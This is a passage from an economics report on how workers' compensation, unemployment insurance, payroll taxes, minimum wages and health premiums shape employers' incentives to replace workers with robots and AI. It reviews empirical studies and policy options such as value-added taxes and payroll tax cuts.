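Clerical workers cost even less to insure. The Ohio Bureau of Workers' Compensation's *Expected Loss Rates* (2026) lists a rate of 1.39 cents per $100 of payroll for clerical staff at private employers, or about $8 a year on a $60,000 salary. The premium is higher, but even at ten times that rate it would be only $83 a year, so workers' compensation gives a firm almost no reason to replace its clerks with software.

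The cost matters more for physical work. The roofer's premium is $1.80 per hour worked, about three-quarters of the employer's payroll tax on the same salary. If lower wages offset 86 percent of the premium, as Gruber and Krueger estimated for higher insurance costs in dangerous jobs, the employer would bear about $485 a year.

Suppose a firm employs ten roofers at $60,000 each and has had many accidents. It buys a machine that lifts materials onto the roof. The machine does the work of two roofers and prevents injuries among the other eight.

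| | Adjustment | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|
| Ten roofers, claims 60 percent higher than expected | 1.3 | $45,013 |
| Eight roofers, same injury record | 1.3 | $36,010 |
| Eight roofers, claims 20 percent higher than expected | 1.1 | $30,470 |

The firm saves $9,003 by employing two fewer people and another $5,540 once its record improves. If it kept all ten roofers and the machine only made their work safer, it would still save $6,925. Safer work doesn't reduce an employer's Social Security tax or 401(k) contributions, which depend on what it pays its staff. The saving from a better record is delayed because the adjustment depends on past claims. Large employers that insure themselves save the cost of an avoided injury immediately.

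### A falling cost

Nationally, workers' compensation covered nearly 150 million jobs and close to $11 trillion in wages in 2023, according to *Workers' Compensation*, a National Academy of Social Insurance report (Murphy and Welch 2026). Benefits totaled $64.1 billion, with 47 percent going to medical care and the rest to cash payments. Self-insured employers paid about a quarter of the benefits.

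Murphy and Welch give a figure of 98 cents per $100 of payroll for workers' compensation. This is almost certainly the cost to employers, because benefits alone come to about 58 cents. Insurers' expenses and profits account for part of the difference. On a $60,000 salary, the employer's cost would be $588 a year. The federal employer survey gives a similar figure, about 1.1 percent of cash pay.

Workers' compensation is becoming a weaker reason to automate, because its costs have been falling relative to pay for a long time. From 2022 to 2023 they fell in 43 of the jurisdictions that Murphy and Welch cover, with the largest drop, 17 percent, in Idaho. In Minnesota the whole system cost 83 cents per $100 of payroll in 2024, about 46 percent less than 20 years earlier after adjusting for the insurance price cycle, according to the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Workers' Compensation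 System Report* (2026). PropertyCasualty360's *Workers' comp market remains strong in 2026 despite emerging pressures* (2026) reports that premiums nationwide fell 0.2 percent in 2025 even though payrolls grew.

Control Engineering's *Yes, robots don't need workers' compensation coverage* argues that automation affects workers' compensation more than any other part of a company's insurance. That is plausible for a factory with dangerous jobs, but no study appears to have tested whether high premiums lead firms to buy machines.

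### Robots and injuries

A firm that replaces workers with robots no longer pays injury insurance premiums for those workers, but it still needs to insure the people who work near the robots. It saves more than the replaced workers' premiums if automation makes these people's jobs safer, and less if it makes them more dangerous.

Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, used US government injury records from about 80,000 workplaces a year, mostly in dangerous industries, from 2005 to 2011. Because they did not know which workplaces had robots, they estimated how many each area had from its mix of industries in 1990 and the number of robots in each industry nationwide. To exclude local causes, such as a struggling factory that cut back on both robots and safety, they relied on differences in how quickly the same industries adopted robots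 in nine European countries.

| Injuries per 100 full-time workers | Average | Effect of 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded injuries | 7.13 | −1.17 |
| Injuries that led to time off, lighter duties or a transfer | 4.19 | −0.84 |
| Injuries that led to time off | 2.15 | +0.13, not statistically significant |

The total injury rate fell by about 16 percent overall and 28 percent in manufacturing. These are rates per worker, so they did not fall simply because robots replaced people. Areas that later gained more robots had not already been getting safer between 1996 and 2001, which makes the robots a more likely cause of the improvement. The most serious injuries did not become less common, although employers may report time off less reliably than other outcomes.

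Gihleb and colleagues estimate that the robots added from 2005 to 2011 saved about $1.7 billion a year in injury costs. This is probably too high, because they applied the average effect to all 153.5 million people who worked in 2011, although they found a clear effect only in manufacturing. They also valued each avoided injury at $23,000, an average that includes serious injuries. Injuries that require only first aid or a few days of lighter duties cost an insurer much less, so premiums may have fallen by a smaller percentage than injuries did.

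In warehouses, robots seem to have had nearly the opposite effect. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes a study of Amazon by Brad Greenwood and two other researchers. Warehouses with robots had 40 percent fewer injuries that made people miss work, but 77 percent more injuries that did not, such as sprains and strains. The robots took over heavy lifting and long walks, while the workers made more repetitive movements and in some cases had to pick two to three times as many items. At that rate, even minor injuries would have fallen per item picked, which matters to the company's costs but does not help injured workers.

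Other figures for Amazon are mixed. OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a report by a coalition of unions, which found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, over 54 percent more than at other sites. The coalition counts injuries as serious if they lead to lighter duties, while Greenwood and his colleagues class many of those cases as less severe, so the two findings may be compatible. Amazon says its robotic sites had lower rates of recorded injuries and of injuries with time off in 2022. This is harder to reconcile with a 77 percent increase in minor injuries, but the company's figures cover a single year and do not adjust for differences between sites.

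A study of 18 countries in Europe, summarised by the technology policy research group ITIF (2025), found that a 10 percent increase in robots per worker reduced manufacturing injuries by about 2 percent. Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* reports that the effect was strongest in countries with powerful unions, such as Finland and Denmark, and absent in countries such as Poland and Greece. Where workers have little protection, employers may use robots to speed up work and spend less on training. Unions cannot be the whole explanation, since Gihleb and colleagues found a large improvement in safety in the United States, where few private-sector workers belong to unions.

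### Injuries that robots cause

Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched claim descriptions and found 1,076 claims for injuries involving robots over 20 years. More than half came from contact with objects and equipment, often when something struck or trapped a worker. Three-quarters of the claims involved people working together with a robot, for example to assemble or weld parts. Welders filed the most claims of any occupation.

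The claims cost $8.3 million, or about $415,000 a year, in a system that insures roughly two-thirds of Ohio's workers. Even if the search missed many cases, robots add very little to the state's insurance costs. The median claim cost $532, but claims from six workers who could never work again made up 49 percent of the total cost. Injuries that kept someone off work for more than a week accounted for 15 percent of the cases and 91 percent of the cost. The main concern for a firm that installs a robot is therefore the small risk of a disabling accident, which could raise its premiums for years.

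Robot-related claims fell by 51 percent over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards and better technology helped. They had no count of the robots in use, so they could not calculate the risk per robot. Many of those injured in the service sector were temporary workers sent to factories, who may have had less training than permanent staff. Injuries to temporary workers often count against the staffing agency's insurance, so the factory's claims record can make a robot look safer than it is.

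Gihleb and colleagues also found that in American areas with more robots, deaths from drugs and alcohol rose by 10.5 percent for each 1.34 additional robots per 1,000 workers, and people reported 14.9 percent more days of poor mental health. They attribute this to job loss and the fear of it. They found no such decline in mental health in Germany, where growth in service jobs largely made up for the factory jobs that robots displaced. Workers' compensation does not generally cover distress after a layoff, so the cost falls on families and public health services rather than raising employers' premiums.

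### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance discourages layoffs because a firm that lays people off later pays a higher tax rate. States call this experience rating. Most of them keep an account for each employer, add the tax it pays and subtract the benefits its former workers receive. They then compare the balance with the employer's taxable payroll:

reserve ratio = (taxes paid − benefits charged) / average taxable payroll

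A firm with a high ratio gets a low tax rate. When it replaces workers with machines and those workers claim benefits, the ratio falls and the firm pays more tax for each worker it still employs.

In 2025 California's unemployment insurance tax applied only to the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly pay, at rates from 1.5 to 6.2 percent for established employers. Suppose a firm there with 100 workers pays the lowest rate, then buys machines and lays off 20 workers. In the worst case, its rate rises to the maximum.

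| | Before the layoffs | After the layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 80 |
| Taxable payroll | $700,000 | $560,000 |
| Tax rate | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| Yearly tax | $10,500 | $34,720 |

The firm pays $24,220 more a year for unemployment insurance despite having fewer workers. But 20 average private-sector workers cost about $1.8 million a year, so the higher tax offsets only about 1.4 percent of the firm's savings on labour and would rarely change the decision to automate.

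The tax is also small compared with the benefits. California pays at most $450 a week for up to 26 weeks, so the 20 workers could receive up to $234,000. Even at the highest rate, the firm would need almost seven years to pay that much in tax. Other employers cover part of the cost in the meantime. A firm that already pays 6.2 percent has even less reason to avoid layoffs, because its rate can't rise further.

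The penalty is so small mainly because the wage ceiling is low. Washington State taxed the first $72,800 of pay in 2025. The same increase of 4.7 percentage points as in the California example would cost an employer there $2,820 a year for each worker earning $60,000, compared with $329 in California. For the 80 remaining workers, that would be $225,600 a year, or about an eighth of the saving on labour. A penalty of that size could make a firm reconsider a machine that was only slightly cheaper than its workers.

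Firms can also avoid the penalty by automating as people leave. Workers who quit without a good reason generally can't claim unemployment benefits, so their departure doesn't raise the employer's rate. A firm with high turnover could replace 20 people with machines over a year or two without laying anyone off.

Experience rating may also encourage automation when an employer expects demand to fall again soon, because laying off a worker could raise its tax rate and switching off a machine would not. High turnover also increases the tax, because the wage ceiling applies separately to each worker. If three people hold the same job in one year and each earns at least $7,000, a California employer pays tax on $21,000 instead of the usual $7,000.

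The penalty for layoffs protects people who already have jobs, while the extra cost of hiring makes machines more attractive for new work. No study appears to measure either effect on automation directly. Unemployment insurance costs so little that both effects are probably small in most states.

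## Evidence from payroll taxes, minimum wages and investment write-offs

Few studies of benefits record what happens to a firm's machines. Economists know more about payroll taxes, minimum wages and tax breaks for equipment, which also change the price of a worker relative to a machine. In several countries, firms bought more automation equipment when workers became more expensive, though the response came mainly from larger firms. Tax breaks that made machines cheaper usually did not reduce total employment.

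### Substitution and scale

When workers become more expensive, a firm has a reason to use more machines for each unit of output. But its costs also rise, so it may raise its prices, sell less and need fewer machines and workers. Economists call the first effect the substitution effect and the second the scale effect.

Suppose a firm uses only labour and machines and sells its product at cost. When labour becomes 1 percent more expensive, the number of machines it uses changes by this percentage:

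*k* × (*σ* − *η*)

Here *k* is labour's share of the firm's costs. *σ* is the percentage by which machines per worker rise when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to machines, and *η* is the percentage by which sales fall when the firm raises its price by 1 percent. If *η* is larger than *σ*, the firm ends up with fewer machines.

The table gives approximate results for a firm with *k* = 0.6 and *σ* = 1.

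| Price change | Response of customers | Workers | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs 10% more | Weak (*η* = 0.5) | −7% | +3% |
| Labour costs 10% more | Strong (*η* = 2) | −16% | −6% |
| Machines cost 10% less | Weak (*η* = 0.5) | −2% | +8% |
| Machines cost 10% less | Strong (*η* = 2) | +4% | +14% |

Machines per worker rise by about 10 percent in every row, yet employment falls by 16 percent in one and rises by 4 percent in another. A change in the number of jobs is therefore poor evidence of automation without data on equipment as well.

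### Payroll tax in Finland

Until 2010, some Finnish employers paid a higher payroll tax because they used a lot of equipment. The rate rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points when a firm's yearly depreciation exceeded €50,500 and was at least 10 percent of its wage bill. Workers received the same benefits either way. *Using Payroll Tax Variation to Unpack the Black Box of Firm-Level Production* (Benzarti and Harju, 2021) compares firms on either side of the threshold.

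Pay was about the same on both sides of the threshold, so employers bore the higher tax. Firms above it had about 9 percent fewer employees and invested 18 percent less in machines and equipment. Neither gap appeared in the years after the government abolished the threshold.

Benzarti and Harju conclude that firms probably did shift from workers toward capital, since labour costs fell relative to the firms' total assets. They conclude that investment still fell because the tax left firms with less cash to invest. The Swedish payroll tax cut supports this explanation, since firms there used some of the extra cash to hire and invest at the same time.

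The job losses were concentrated among routine and manual workers, whose numbers fell by about 21 percent, while the number of senior staff rose by about 6 percent. Firms' spending on outside inputs, which includes outsourcing, also fell, so they had not simply outsourced the routine work.

The design of the tax makes the investment result hard to apply elsewhere. A Finnish firm that bought a machine could push its depreciation over the threshold and then owe more tax on every worker. Benzarti and Harju excluded firms clustered around the threshold, but other firms near it still had a reason to delay purchases. A health premium does not rise when an employer buys equipment, so the Finnish evidence is more useful for judging how premiums affect jobs than how they affect investment in machines.

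### Payroll tax in Norway

Norway provides a cleaner test. Its payroll tax rate for employers ranged from 0 to 14.1 percent depending on where their workers lived, with lower rates in remote areas. After a European court ruled against this system, the government began raising most of the low rates in 2004. *Taxing Labor* (Ku, Schönberg and Schreiner, 2026) compares firms that expected an average increase of 6.1 percentage points with firms that expected almost none.

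Wages did not fall to offset the tax. This fits the French evidence, since Norwegian workers receive the same social security benefits whatever rate their employer pays.

| Outcome | Effect of a tax increase of about 6 points |
|---|---|
| Employment | −6% |
| Firms importing automation equipment | +2.1 points, from 23% |
| Total capital investment | +7%, not statistically significant |
| Capital investment per worker | +14% |
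| Value added per worker | +6% |

The equipment included robots, automatic machine tools, conveyors and regulating instruments. Nearly half of the increase in investment per worker came from the firms having fewer workers. The rise in automation imports is better evidence of substitution, although the measure covers only whether a firm imported any such equipment and excludes machines bought from Norwegian suppliers.

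The share of larger firms importing automation equipment rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share of medium-sized firms did not increase. A machine often has a high initial cost, including installation and training, which a firm with few workers cannot easily recover. The study counted firms as larger if their yearly wage bill was above about $750,000, enough for roughly 20 workers, so not all of them would count as large in the United States. It excluded very small firms because a subsidy protected them from most of the tax increase.

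Some firms also tried to develop their own ways of saving labour. Among firms that did research, spending on it rose by about 23 percent, but the share of firms doing any research fell. A research tax credit introduced in 2002 may account for part of the increase in spending.

The firms cut employment by hiring fewer people and opening fewer new sites. Existing staff were no more likely to lose their jobs. Oi's theory of labour as a quasi-fixed cost predicts this pattern.

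European regulators unexpectedly allowed the lower rates again, and Norway restored them in 2007. Employment at the affected firms had not recovered by 2010, which Ku and colleagues attribute to a lasting change in how the firms produced. A temporary increase in the cost of benefits could also have a lasting effect, since a firm that has already bought a machine has little reason to go back to workers.

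The Norwegian tax is most like a rise in health premiums that brings no better coverage, since workers get nothing in return for either. It is a poor guide to the effects of employer contributions to a 401(k), which workers can see and value. The Norwegian results are also a reason to be cautious about the IT spending results for health premiums. In Norway, labour costs rose by about 5 percent and total investment by perhaps 7 percent. The premium study implies that IT budgets rise by 8 to 22 percent when labour costs rise by only about 1 percent. IT is a small part of investment and may respond more, but the difference is very large.

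### Britain's 2025 increase

In April 2025 the British government raised the employer rate of National Insurance, the country's main payroll tax, by 1.2 percentage points to 15 percent, according to YouGov's *Budget 2024*. It also lowered the salary at which employers start paying the tax, from £9,100 a year to £5,000.

The lower threshold works much like a health premium because it adds the same £615 a year to the cost of each worker who earns more than £9,100. Together the two changes cost an employer about £650 a year for a part-time worker on £12,000, or 5.4 percent of pay, and £866 for someone on £30,000, or 2.9 percent. An allowance reduces or cancels the bill for small employers.

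The Bank of England asked more than 2,000 firms how they would respond. The expectations in the table come from Cyprus Mail's *UK firms plan to raise prices and cut employment after tax hike* (2025), and the later answers come from Purkess's *Businesses cutting jobs and lowering wages not surprising*.

| Response | Firms that expected it | Firms that later reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower profits or margins | 61% | 66% |
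| Fewer staff | 53% | 46% |
| Smaller pay rises or lower wages | 39% | 20% |

Fewer firms seem to have recovered the cost from wages than had planned to, although the wording of the two surveys may have differed. Before the increase, 54 percent also expected to raise prices.

Employment growth weakened sharply at firms that said they had cut staff because of the tax but stayed at about 2.1 percent at firms that said they had not, according to the Bank of England's *Latest results from the Decision Maker Panel survey* (2025). This comparison cannot establish how many jobs were lost because of the tax, since it groups firms by whether they reported such cuts. A company with falling sales may also blame the tax for cuts it would have made anyway.

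The evidence on automation is weaker still. Particle News' *One in Three UK Firms Plan Job Cuts* cites a survey by the accountancy firm S&W in which around 60 percent of firms said they were speeding up investment in automation. Many of them might have bought AI tools in 2025 even if the tax had not gone up, and the minimum wage rose in the same month as the tax.

Other employers planned to invest less. FM Business Daily's *Looming National Insurance changes prompt widespread plans to cut hiring* (2025) reports that 24 percent of businesses expecting higher employment costs were cancelling or scaling back plans to invest or expand. Both surveys could be accurate if firms cancelled new premises but bought more software, or if cash-rich firms automated while others cut back. Neither survey measured what firms bought.

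### Social insurance in China

Chinese employers must contribute to pensions, health insurance and other social insurance, but many have long paid less than the law requires. A Social Insurance Law that took effect in 2011 put more pressure on them to pay. *Labor protection and enterprise digital transformation* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that the law raised companies' labour costs, which led them to adopt more digital technology. The effect was larger at companies that could raise money easily.

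*Social insurance contribution and firms' digital transformation* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) also found that higher contributions increased the use of digital technology, especially at labour-intensive companies. The study covered companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2007 to 2017. Its results are relevant here because social insurance is closer to American benefits than a minimum wage is. But digital technology includes online sales and accounting systems that replace few workers, and listed companies can raise money more easily than most employers.

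A larger test is now under way in China. Tax authorities are making firms pay social security contributions on workers' full wages, and most areas have given them three to five years to comply, according to Caixin Global's *China's Drive to Shore Up Social Security Funds Brings a Payroll Shock* (2026). Full contributions come to about 35 percent of wages, and a 2025 white paper found that about two-thirds of companies underpaid. Economists expect the drive to speed up automation and outsourcing.

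Part of the cost is already falling on workers. One company with 5,000 employees expects to pay an extra 10 million yuan, or 2,000 yuan per worker, and is considering pay cuts or layoffs. Kirton, Gao and Zhang also report that some firms lowered wages after a 2025 court ruling against agreements to avoid social insurance. Such pay cuts weaken firms' incentive to automate.

### Minimum wages and robots

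An employer cannot offset a minimum wage increase by lowering wages, although it may be able to cut benefits or training. Studies of minimum wages therefore come close to measuring how firms respond when they must bear a higher labour cost themselves.

*Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines US census data with records of robot imports from 1992 to 2021. It mainly compares similar manufacturers on opposite sides of a state border, which share a local economy but face different minimum wages. A 10 percent higher minimum wage increased robot adoption by about 8 percent relative to the average.

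The 8 percent is a proportional increase, not a rise of 8 percentage points. If 1 percent of manufacturers would otherwise have adopted robots, a 10 percent higher minimum wage would raise the share to 1.08 percent.

Most factory workers earn more than the minimum wage, so a 10 percent increase in it raises a typical manufacturer's total labour costs by much less than 10 percent. Firms may therefore respond more strongly to labour costs than the estimate first suggests. The sample contains roughly 240,000 single-location firms (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI economist who found 'significant and disproportionate impact' on entry-level jobs*). It leaves out companies with several plants, which can more easily spread the cost of learning to use robots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure how employment changed after firms bought robots.

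In *Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China*, Fan, Hu and Tang (2021) compared neighbouring cities on opposite sides of provincial borders. They found that minimum wages had almost no effect on robot adoption from 2004 to 2007. From 2008 to 2012, however, a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raised the probability that a firm adopted robots by 0.11 percentage points, more than half the average probability of 0.19 percent.

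One likely explanation is that robots had become cheaper or more capable while Chinese wages were rising, so more firms were close to the point where a robot and a worker cost the same. A small response to labour costs at one time is therefore weak evidence that the response will stay small as machines improve.

*Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms' Robot Adoption in China*, by Freeman, Liu and colleagues, also found that minimum wages increased robot adoption, especially at large firms and in industries with much routine work. It estimates that one robot replaced about 15 workers, yet firms that used robots employed more people overall. The scale effect can explain both findings if robots let these firms lower their costs and take customers from competitors. Jobs at the competitors may have disappeared as a result.

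Lichtenberg describes similar results from two other countries. After Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5 percent in 2016, medium-sized and large firms used more robots. After Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015, plants with many workers in simple, routine manual jobs were the most likely to adopt robots.

These results apply best to benefits in jobs at or near the minimum wage. They overstate the effect of benefits in better-paid jobs, where lower wages can offset part of the cost. If lower wages offset 80 percent of a benefit's cost, the benefit raises labour costs by only a fifth as much as a minimum wage rise of the same amount.

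### Tax breaks for equipment

Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2020) compared counties whose industries gained a lot from bonus depreciation with counties whose industries gained little. As Acemoglu and colleagues report, investment rose by 3.3 percent more in the counties that gained more, employment rose by 2 percent more, and wages did not change. The rise in employment suggests that firms do not replace workers whenever a tax break makes machines slightly cheaper.

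In a study of individual manufacturing plants, Curtis and colleagues also found that bonus depreciation increased employment, including an 8.1 percent increase among non-production workers. Equitable Growth's *Recent working paper explores connection between capital investment and labor demand* explains that the tax break lowered the plants' costs, so they produced more and needed more workers. Average earnings fell by 2.7 percent, apparently because the plants hired different kinds of workers.

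The employment gains seem to have been larger at plants that also added robots. Growing sales may have led these plants both to hire and to buy robots, so the robots did not necessarily create the jobs. Competitors may also have lost jobs as these plants grew, and the county comparison captures those losses only at firms in the same county.

Particular kinds of jobs can also be lost without a fall in total employment. Tuzel and Zhang (2021), in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs*, studied states that adopted a federal rule letting eligible firms deduct the cost of equipment sooner. The firms bought more equipment and employed more skilled workers, but fewer people in routine jobs. Like the Finnish results, this suggests that the relative cost of labour affects which workers a firm employs as well as how many.

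In 2018 South Korea cut its tax credit for automation equipment from 7 to 3 percent for large firms, according to ITIF's *Industries Impacted by Quasi-Robot Tax South Korea Reduced Industrial Robot Installations* (2026). This raised the after-credit cost of a $100,000 robot by $4,000, more than the roughly $2,300 a US corporation gains by expensing $100,000 of five-year equipment instead of following the ordinary depreciation schedule.

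Holtmann, Braun and colleagues found that automation investment fell sharply in industries where the cut affected many firms, and that the affected firms employed more people. Firms with limited access to finance reduced their total investment, while others shifted their spending away from robots.

The Korean and American findings are compatible because the tax breaks covered different equipment. Bonus depreciation applies to delivery vans and laptops as well as robots, and much of this equipment helps people work. Korea's credit applied to machines that are more likely to replace workers. A targeted tax break can therefore affect automation even if a broader one has little effect on total employment.

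Studies of bonus depreciation are weak evidence of how benefits affect employment. The tax break and a benefit that is not offset by lower wages may encourage firms to replace workers with machines to the same degree. But the tax break lowers a firm's costs, so it can grow and add jobs, whereas the benefit raises costs, so the firm shrinks and cuts jobs.

### AI adoption and wages

Nearly all the evidence on labour costs and automation concerns robots, machine tools and other equipment. AI requires less upfront investment when a firm pays by usage, so small employers that could not afford a robot may respond more readily to higher labour costs. They can also stop paying for AI, which should make the effects of a temporary cost increase easier to reverse than in Norway.

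*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) provides early evidence on how AI adoption varies with pay. It measures the use of AI agents in different occupations from configuration files on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Better-paid occupations generally used agents more. This relationship weakened by nearly 40 percent after the analysis adjusted for how well current AI tools could handle each occupation's tasks, and among occupations that require at least a master's degree, better-paid occupations used agents less.

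A firm saves more by automating an hour of expensive work, which may explain part of the link between pay and adoption. But GitHub's users mostly work with software, and high-paid occupations may use agents because their workers are quick to try new tools. The comparison also does not involve a change in labour costs. No study appears to have used a change in payroll tax, minimum wages or benefits to test whether it makes firms adopt AI.

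## Proposals to narrow the gap

Governments can make workers cheaper relative to machines by changing how employers pay for benefits, cutting payroll tax or taxing machines more. They can also rely more on taxes that apply equally whether a person or a machine does the work. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options from a robot tax to a tax on the electricity that data centres use. Politicians designed many of the 2026 proposals mainly to raise money from the AI industry, and several would hardly affect a firm's choice between a worker and a machine.

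### Health insurance as a percentage of pay

If employers financed health coverage with a tax on wages instead of a flat premium, cleaners would cost less to employ and managers would cost more. *The Health Wedge and Labor Market Inequality* (Finkelstein, McQuillan and colleagues, 2023) estimates the effects this change would have had in 2019.

The model covers full-time workers aged 25 to 64. About 66 percent of them held a policy through their employer, at an average premium of $11,764, so the cost averaged $7,758 across all workers in the model. A payroll tax of 11.06 percent would have raised the same amount, and anyone who earned under about $70,000 would have paid less than $7,758 in tax.

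In the simplest version of the model, competition makes a worker's total cost equal to the value of the work, *V*. The wage is then *V* − *H* with a premium of *H* dollars, or *V*/(1 + *t*) with a payroll tax at rate *t*. The full version also treats graduates and non-graduates as imperfect substitutes. The last two rows of the table add the premium or the tax to the wages in the model.

| | No college degree | College degree |
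|---|---|---|
| Average earnings, 2019 | $50,179 | $96,304 |
| Change in earnings | +$1,660 | −$2,181 |
| Change in number employed | +495,420 | −408,588 |
| Worker's total cost with premiums | $57,937 | $104,062 |
| Worker's total cost with a payroll tax | $57,572 | $104,533 |

Once wages have adjusted, a worker without a degree would cost the firm only $365 less than before, because higher pay offsets most of the saving. The change would therefore raise low wages without making machines much less attractive.

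Until wages adjusted, the effect on automation would be larger. A non-graduate would cost about $2,200 less to employ and a graduate about $2,900 more, so firms would have less reason to automate low-paid jobs and more reason to automate well-paid ones, including much of the office work that AI can now do.

The estimate of nearly 500,000 jobs ranges from about 318,000 to 808,000 under other assumptions about how readily people take jobs. Finkelstein and colleagues compare the 0.52 percentage point rise in non-graduate employment with a fall of about 0.4 points that research attributes to the robots installed between 1993 and 2007. But their model assumes that the same people keep the same coverage and leaves out part-time work, outsourcing and offshoring, which are common ways to avoid premiums.

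Econlib's *Taxing Higher Earners and Subsidizing Lower Earners Would Reduce Inequality* objects that a premium is not a tax and that an 11 percent payroll tax is large. The tax would replace premiums of the same total value, but unlike them, it would take a share of every raise. A worker in the 22 percent bracket now keeps about 65 cents of each dollar an employer spends on a raise, and would keep about 59 cents under the tax. The model leaves out any effect on how much people work, because the people in it decide only whether to work.

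The study does not recommend the change. Brookings' *The health wedge and labor market inequality* (2023) describes the partial step of replacing the health exclusion with a tax credit that shrinks as income rises. The credit would give low-paid workers more of the tax benefit, but their employers would still pay the same premium for each of them.

Firms could also charge well-paid staff more for coverage and low-paid staff less, which federal law allows. Few do so to any great extent. They would risk losing their best-paid employees to competitors, and the managers who design health plans would pay more themselves.

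### Coal royalties and a tax on value added

The US coal industry once financed pensions and health care with a charge on output. In 1946 the federal government, which had seized the mines during a strike, agreed with the miners' union on a welfare fund that would receive 5 cents for each ton of coal. The charge reached 40 cents a ton by 1952. A mine that produced 1,000 tons a day then owed $400 a day whether it employed 150 miners or 75, so replacing miners with machines did not reduce its contribution.

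The mines mechanised anyway. John L. Lewis, the union's president, accepted machines in return for higher pay, and employment in soft-coal mines fell from over 400,000 in the late 1940s to under 150,000 in the early 1960s, partly because of competition from oil and gas. That competition also reduced the fund's income, since the royalty depended on coal production, and the fund cut pensions and gave up its hospitals. Removing benefits from the cost of a worker does little to slow automation when machines save much more than the benefits cost.

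In 1998 Italy replaced employers' health contributions and several business taxes with IRAP, a regional tax on the value that firms add. The standard rate was 4.25 percent, and the broader base included wages, profits and interest. Firms could deduct depreciation on their machines but not wages.

The machine in the earlier example earns $22,000 a year, of which $15,000 covers wear. At 4.25 percent, the tax is about $300 on the machine and $935 on $22,000 of wages. A health contribution charged only on wages would not have taxed the machine at all, so the reform narrowed the gap without closing it. In 2015 Italy went further and let firms deduct the full cost of permanent employees. The tax no longer falls on those workers' wages, only on profits and interest, and the government collects less.

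### Employer contributions in other countries

The table shows taxes on a single worker with average pay in 2025. The figures come from the OECD's *Effective tax rates on labour income in 2025*, except for the US employer share, which is based on the 7.65 percent payroll tax rate. Labour cost here means the wage plus the employer's compulsory contributions.

| Country | Employer contributions, share of labour cost | All taxes on labour, share of labour cost |
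|---|---|---|
| France | 26.7% | 47.2% |
| Germany | 17.3% | 49.3% |
| Canada | 8.7% | 32.1% |
| United States | About 7% | 30.0% |
| Australia | 5.8% | 27.9% |
| Lithuania | 1.8% | 39.8% |
| Denmark | 0.8% | 35.8% |
| New Zealand | 0% | 20.8% |

France has the highest employer share in the OECD, according to Emerging Europe's *Driving a wedge*. The US figure leaves out health premiums because employers pay them to private insurers. Premiums make up about another 7 percent of private employers' costs, and including them roughly doubles the US share.

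A low employer share of contributions does not necessarily make workers cheap. Lithuania moved most employer contributions onto workers in 2019 and required firms to raise gross wages to match, so labour costs stayed about the same. Denmark pays for health care mainly out of general taxes, which also apply to pensions and investment income, so less of the cost falls on wages.

Labour taxes rose most in the United Kingdom in 2025, by 2.45 percent of labour cost. The OECD's *Taxing Wages 2026* (2026) attributes the rise partly to the increase in employers' National Insurance.

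### Cutting payroll tax

Acemoglu and colleagues' model supports a lower tax on labour. A payroll tax cut would be the simplest way to provide it, but the government would lose a lot of revenue. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026) cites official estimates that in 2026 payroll taxes will raise $1.8 trillion in federal revenue and the corporate tax $404 billion. Each percentage point of the 15.3 percent payroll tax rate therefore raises roughly $120 billion. Abolishing the employer's half would cost about $900 billion a year, more than twice what the corporate tax raises.

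If Congress cut payroll taxes, it would have to cut the pensions and health care they fund or pay for them from other taxes. In 2011 and 2012, it lowered workers' Social Security tax by 2 percentage points and replaced the lost money with general revenue. Some supporters of Social Security oppose this approach because they think workers' contributions protect the programme from cuts. But Medicare already receives much of its money from general revenue and has remained politically secure.

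A payroll tax cut might also do less for employment than its cost suggests. If wages rose by the amount of the cut, workers would gain but would cost employers as much as before. But when Sweden cut payroll tax for young workers, employers kept the saving and hired more of them. In Norway, employment had still not recovered three years after the government restored lower rates, so a cut is probably better at preventing automation than at reversing it.

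Congress could exempt only the first part of each worker's pay from the employer's payroll tax, which would cost less than exempting all of it. Britain exempts the first £5,000 a year. A US exemption for the first $10,000 would save an employer $765 per worker, which is almost 5 percent of the cost of a part-time worker on $15,000 but less than 1 percent for someone on $100,000. It would cost the government about $120 billion a year for 160 million workers and would offset part of the burden that a flat health premium puts on low-paid jobs.

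### When automation shrinks the payroll base

If automation reduces total wages, payroll tax brings in less, while the government still owes pensions to people who have already earned them. To raise the same amount, it has to charge the remaining workers and their employers a higher rate:

rate = benefits to finance / taxable wages

| Taxable wages | Rate needed | Tax on a $60,000 salary, both halves |
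|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15.3% | $9,180 |
| 10% lower | 17.0% | $10,200 |
| 25% lower | 20.4% | $12,240 |

The higher rate gives firms another reason to automate. With *D* and *S* both at 0.5, as in the earlier example of a $30 job, an increase from 15.3 to 17 percent would lower wages by a little under 1 percent and employment by about 0.4 percent. Taxable wages would fall by a further 1.3 percent, so the rate would have to rise by another 0.2 points. Later increases would be smaller, and the rate would soon settle, although it would rise further if machines could easily replace most workers.

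Financing health insurance with a payroll tax would add to the problem. If taxable wages fell by 10 percent and everyone kept their coverage, the 11.06 percent rate would have to rise to 12.3 percent. Under the present system, one firm's automation does not raise another firm's premiums, but people who lose their jobs usually also lose their insurance.

The payroll tax base can also shrink when total wages do not. If automation eliminates two $50,000 jobs and leads to a $100,000 raise for an engineer who already earns more than the Social Security ceiling, Social Security loses $12,400 a year.

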